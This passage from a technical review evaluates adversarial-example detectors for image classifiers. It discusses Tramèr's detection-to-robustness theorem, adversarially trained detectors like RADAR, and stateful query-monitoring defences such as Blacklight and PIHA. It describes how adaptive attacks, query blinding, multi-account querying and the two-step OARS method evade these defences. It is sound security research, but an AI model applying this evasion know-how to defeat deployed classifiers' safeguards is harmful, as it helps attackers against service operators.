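| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L∞, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet | L∞, 26/255 | 7% | 5% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

Many of the original papers tested only static attacks, so the implied figures hold only if no other attack does better. The check can also miss a weak detector. For example, Roth and colleagues' claim looks plausible in the last row, even though logit matching had already defeated their detector completely.

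The factor of two fits closely for certified defences, and a weak attack cannot inflate their figures. One classifier had 39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a separately developed detector had 37% at 8/255.

The theorem does not disprove any of these claims. The constructed classifier may have to search an enormous number of images each time the detector rejects one, so it is impractical. A detector could be as good as claimed if unlimited computation at classification time made robust classification much easier, but Tramèr knows of no method that gains robustness this way. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so a lack of data seems to limit robustness, and the construction uses no more data than the detector did. Later scaling studies found that more computation during training does help, but the construction adds computation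 only when it classifies an image. An unexpectedly strong detector is therefore possible, but claiming one would also mean claiming a breakthrough in robust classification.

### Detectors trained on adaptive attacks

Adversarial training works for classifiers, so researchers have tried it on detectors. Asymmetrical adversarial training (Yin and colleagues, 2020) trains one detector per class to give high scores to clean images of that class and low scores to images of other classes, even after those other images have been attacked. In one version, an ordinary classifier picks a class, and the system accepts the image if that class's detector scores it highly enough. In the other, the system picks the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the image if that score is too low.

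Tramèr and colleagues initially expected this defence to hold up. Its proposers had designed a sensible adaptive attack, but after fooling the classifier, the attack raised whichever wrong class's score was highest, even if the classifier had chosen a different wrong class. If the classifier labelled an image "ship" but the highest wrong score belonged to "truck", the attack raised the truck detector's score, which doesn't affect whether the system accepts the image as a ship. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn and raised only that class's score. On CIFAR-10, at an L∞ budget of 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11% for the first version and from 55% to 37% for the second. Doubling the steps and adding ten restarts lowered it by only about one more point. The remaining robustness was less than PGD training gives without a detector.

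*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024) reported much better results for a method called RADAR, which leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a separate detector on examples that orthogonal PGD generates against both the classifier and the detector. Before this training, the detectors recognised ordinary PGD examples perfectly, but orthogonal PGD evaded them 84% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 98% of the time on both SVHN and a 50-class subset of ImageNet. After the training, orthogonal PGD succeeded about 1% of the time on CIFAR-10 and almost never on the other two datasets. These tests used an L∞ budget of 16/255 and a false positive rate of 5%.

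Several details suggest that the attack was too weak. The test used the same attack as the training, plus the closely related selective version, much as early evaluations of FGSM training did. The attack succeeded up to 17% of the time at smaller budgets but became less successful as the budget grew, which is one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs. Lapid and colleagues saw the attacker's loss level off after a few steps and took this as evidence of robustness, but the loss also levels off when an attack gets stuck.

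Tramèr's theorem gives another reason to doubt the detector's results. The ResNet-50 classifier had 93.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and no attack at 16/255 evaded its detector, which had a 5% false positive rate. By the theorem, these results imply that a classifier with at least 88% robust accuracy at 8/255 exists, but the highest robust accuracy recorded under AutoAttack is 73.7%.

Lapid and colleagues ran these tests themselves. They also compared RADAR with the honeypot defence, DLA and SID, but the figures for those three are Bryniarski and colleagues' results converted to accuracies.

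### Detectors of 2025 and 2026

*Learning to Verify* (2026) makes a more modest claim for a detector trained on adaptive attacks. When PGD targeted both the classifier and the detector, 53.8% of the adversarial examples that fooled the classifier also got past the detector, compared with 99.8% without the adaptive training.

Other recent papers also test their detectors against adaptive attacks. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers, uses orthogonal PGD, BPDA and a gradient-free attack. *GraphRectify* (2026) transfers a detector from one network to another and tests it with four attacks that target both the classifier and the detector, at an L∞ budget of 8/255. *USAD* (2026) compares groups of images with a statistical test, and its white-box attacker raises the classifier's loss while lowering the test statistic.

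*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an AUC of about 95% to 99% on static PGD attacks. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random clean image. A high AUC on static attacks is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who knows about the detector. Among the detectors RADAR started from, those with a perfect AUC on PGD examples often had an AUC of zero under orthogonal PGD. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) presents a detector that needs no training. It acknowledges that an attacker who targets the detector's score could bring it close to the value for a clean image, though the attack would then succeed less often or distort the image more.

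All of these test results come from the papers that proposed the detectors, and no one else seems to have published a re-test. Most of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 had also passed adaptive tests in their original papers.

### Watching a series of queries

A company that offers a classifier online can look for signs of an attack across many images instead of judging each one separately. Black-box attackers usually submit many similar images to learn which changes help. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector that stores each user's recent queries. A neural network converts every image to a short list of numbers, with similar-looking images getting similar lists. If a new image is too close, on average, to its 50 nearest neighbours in the user's history, the system cancels the account. Chen,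 Carlini and Wagner set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if a user submitted them in random order.

The first two attacks tested use only the predicted label and aim for a chosen class, at an L∞ budget of 0.05. NES, which estimates gradients from random changes much as SPSA does, needed 325,200 queries on average and triggered 6,377 detections. The Boundary Attack, which moves along the boundary between two classes, needed 14,720 queries and triggered 288. Both averaged about one detection every 51 queries, so the system detected the attacker almost as soon as it had enough past queries to compare. Both attacks eventually succeeded every time, but an attacker would need to open hundreds or thousands of accounts.

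Chen and colleagues then tried to hide the similarity by rotating, shifting or brightening each image before submitting it, a technique they called query blinding. Some versions reduced the number of detections, but each still triggered at least a hundred on average. Query monitoring cannot catch transfer attacks, which need no queries, so Chen and colleagues proposed combining it with ensemble adversarial training.

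Later systems such as Blacklight and PIHA compare new images with queries from all users, so opening more accounts does not help. They reject similar queries instead of banning anyone. Blacklight's proposers reported that no attack succeeded, even with query blinding. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, noticed that each rejection tells the attacker something about the defence. Their method, OARS, has two parts:

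1. Submit varied copies of an image and adjust how much they differ until the system rejects only a chosen share of them.
2. Run an ordinary black-box attack with changes of that size, and replace any rejected query with a new random one.

The table shows success rates on 100 images. The perturbation budget is 0.05, measured in L∞ for NES and Square Attack and in a scaled L2 for SurFree. SurFree searches random directions for the nearest class boundary.

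| Defence | Dataset | Attack | Unmodified | Query blinding | OARS | Mean queries with OARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | CIFAR-10 | NES | 0% | 0% | 99% | 1,540 |
| Blacklight | CIFAR-10 | Square Attack | 0% | 33% | 93% | 218 |
| Blacklight | ImageNet | NES | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| PIHA | CIFAR-10 | Square Attack | 29% | 35% | 99% | 191 |
| PIHA | ImageNet | SurFree | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1,892 |

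Feng and colleagues estimate that the extra queries would cost an attacker only $1 to $18. Some combinations of attack, defense and dataset had lower success rates, such as 38% for the Boundary Attack against Blacklight on ImageNet, but an attacker needs only one method that works.

Unmodified attacks spread over a few accounts were enough to beat Chen and colleagues' detector, without OARS. Square Attack succeeded on 98% of images using two accounts on average, and NES succeeded on all of them using 18. The contrast with the earlier figures is partly due to easier conditions, since both attacks had access to class probabilities. But HopSkipJump, which had access only to labels and aimed for a chosen class, also succeeded every time with about 21 accounts, though it used an L2 budget. The number of accounts an attacker needs therefore depends heavily on how efficient the attack is, and newer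 attacks need far fewer queries.

A stricter similarity threshold would catch more attacks, but it would also reject more legitimate users who happen to submit similar pictures. Feng and colleagues still had a high success rate when they raised Blacklight's threshold. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived upper limits on the detection rate that a broad class of these systems can reach at a given false positive rate. According to *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023), measuring this trade-off reliably requires an attacker who adapts to the defence. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes the problem to comparing a new query with one earlier query at a time, and proposes a replacement.
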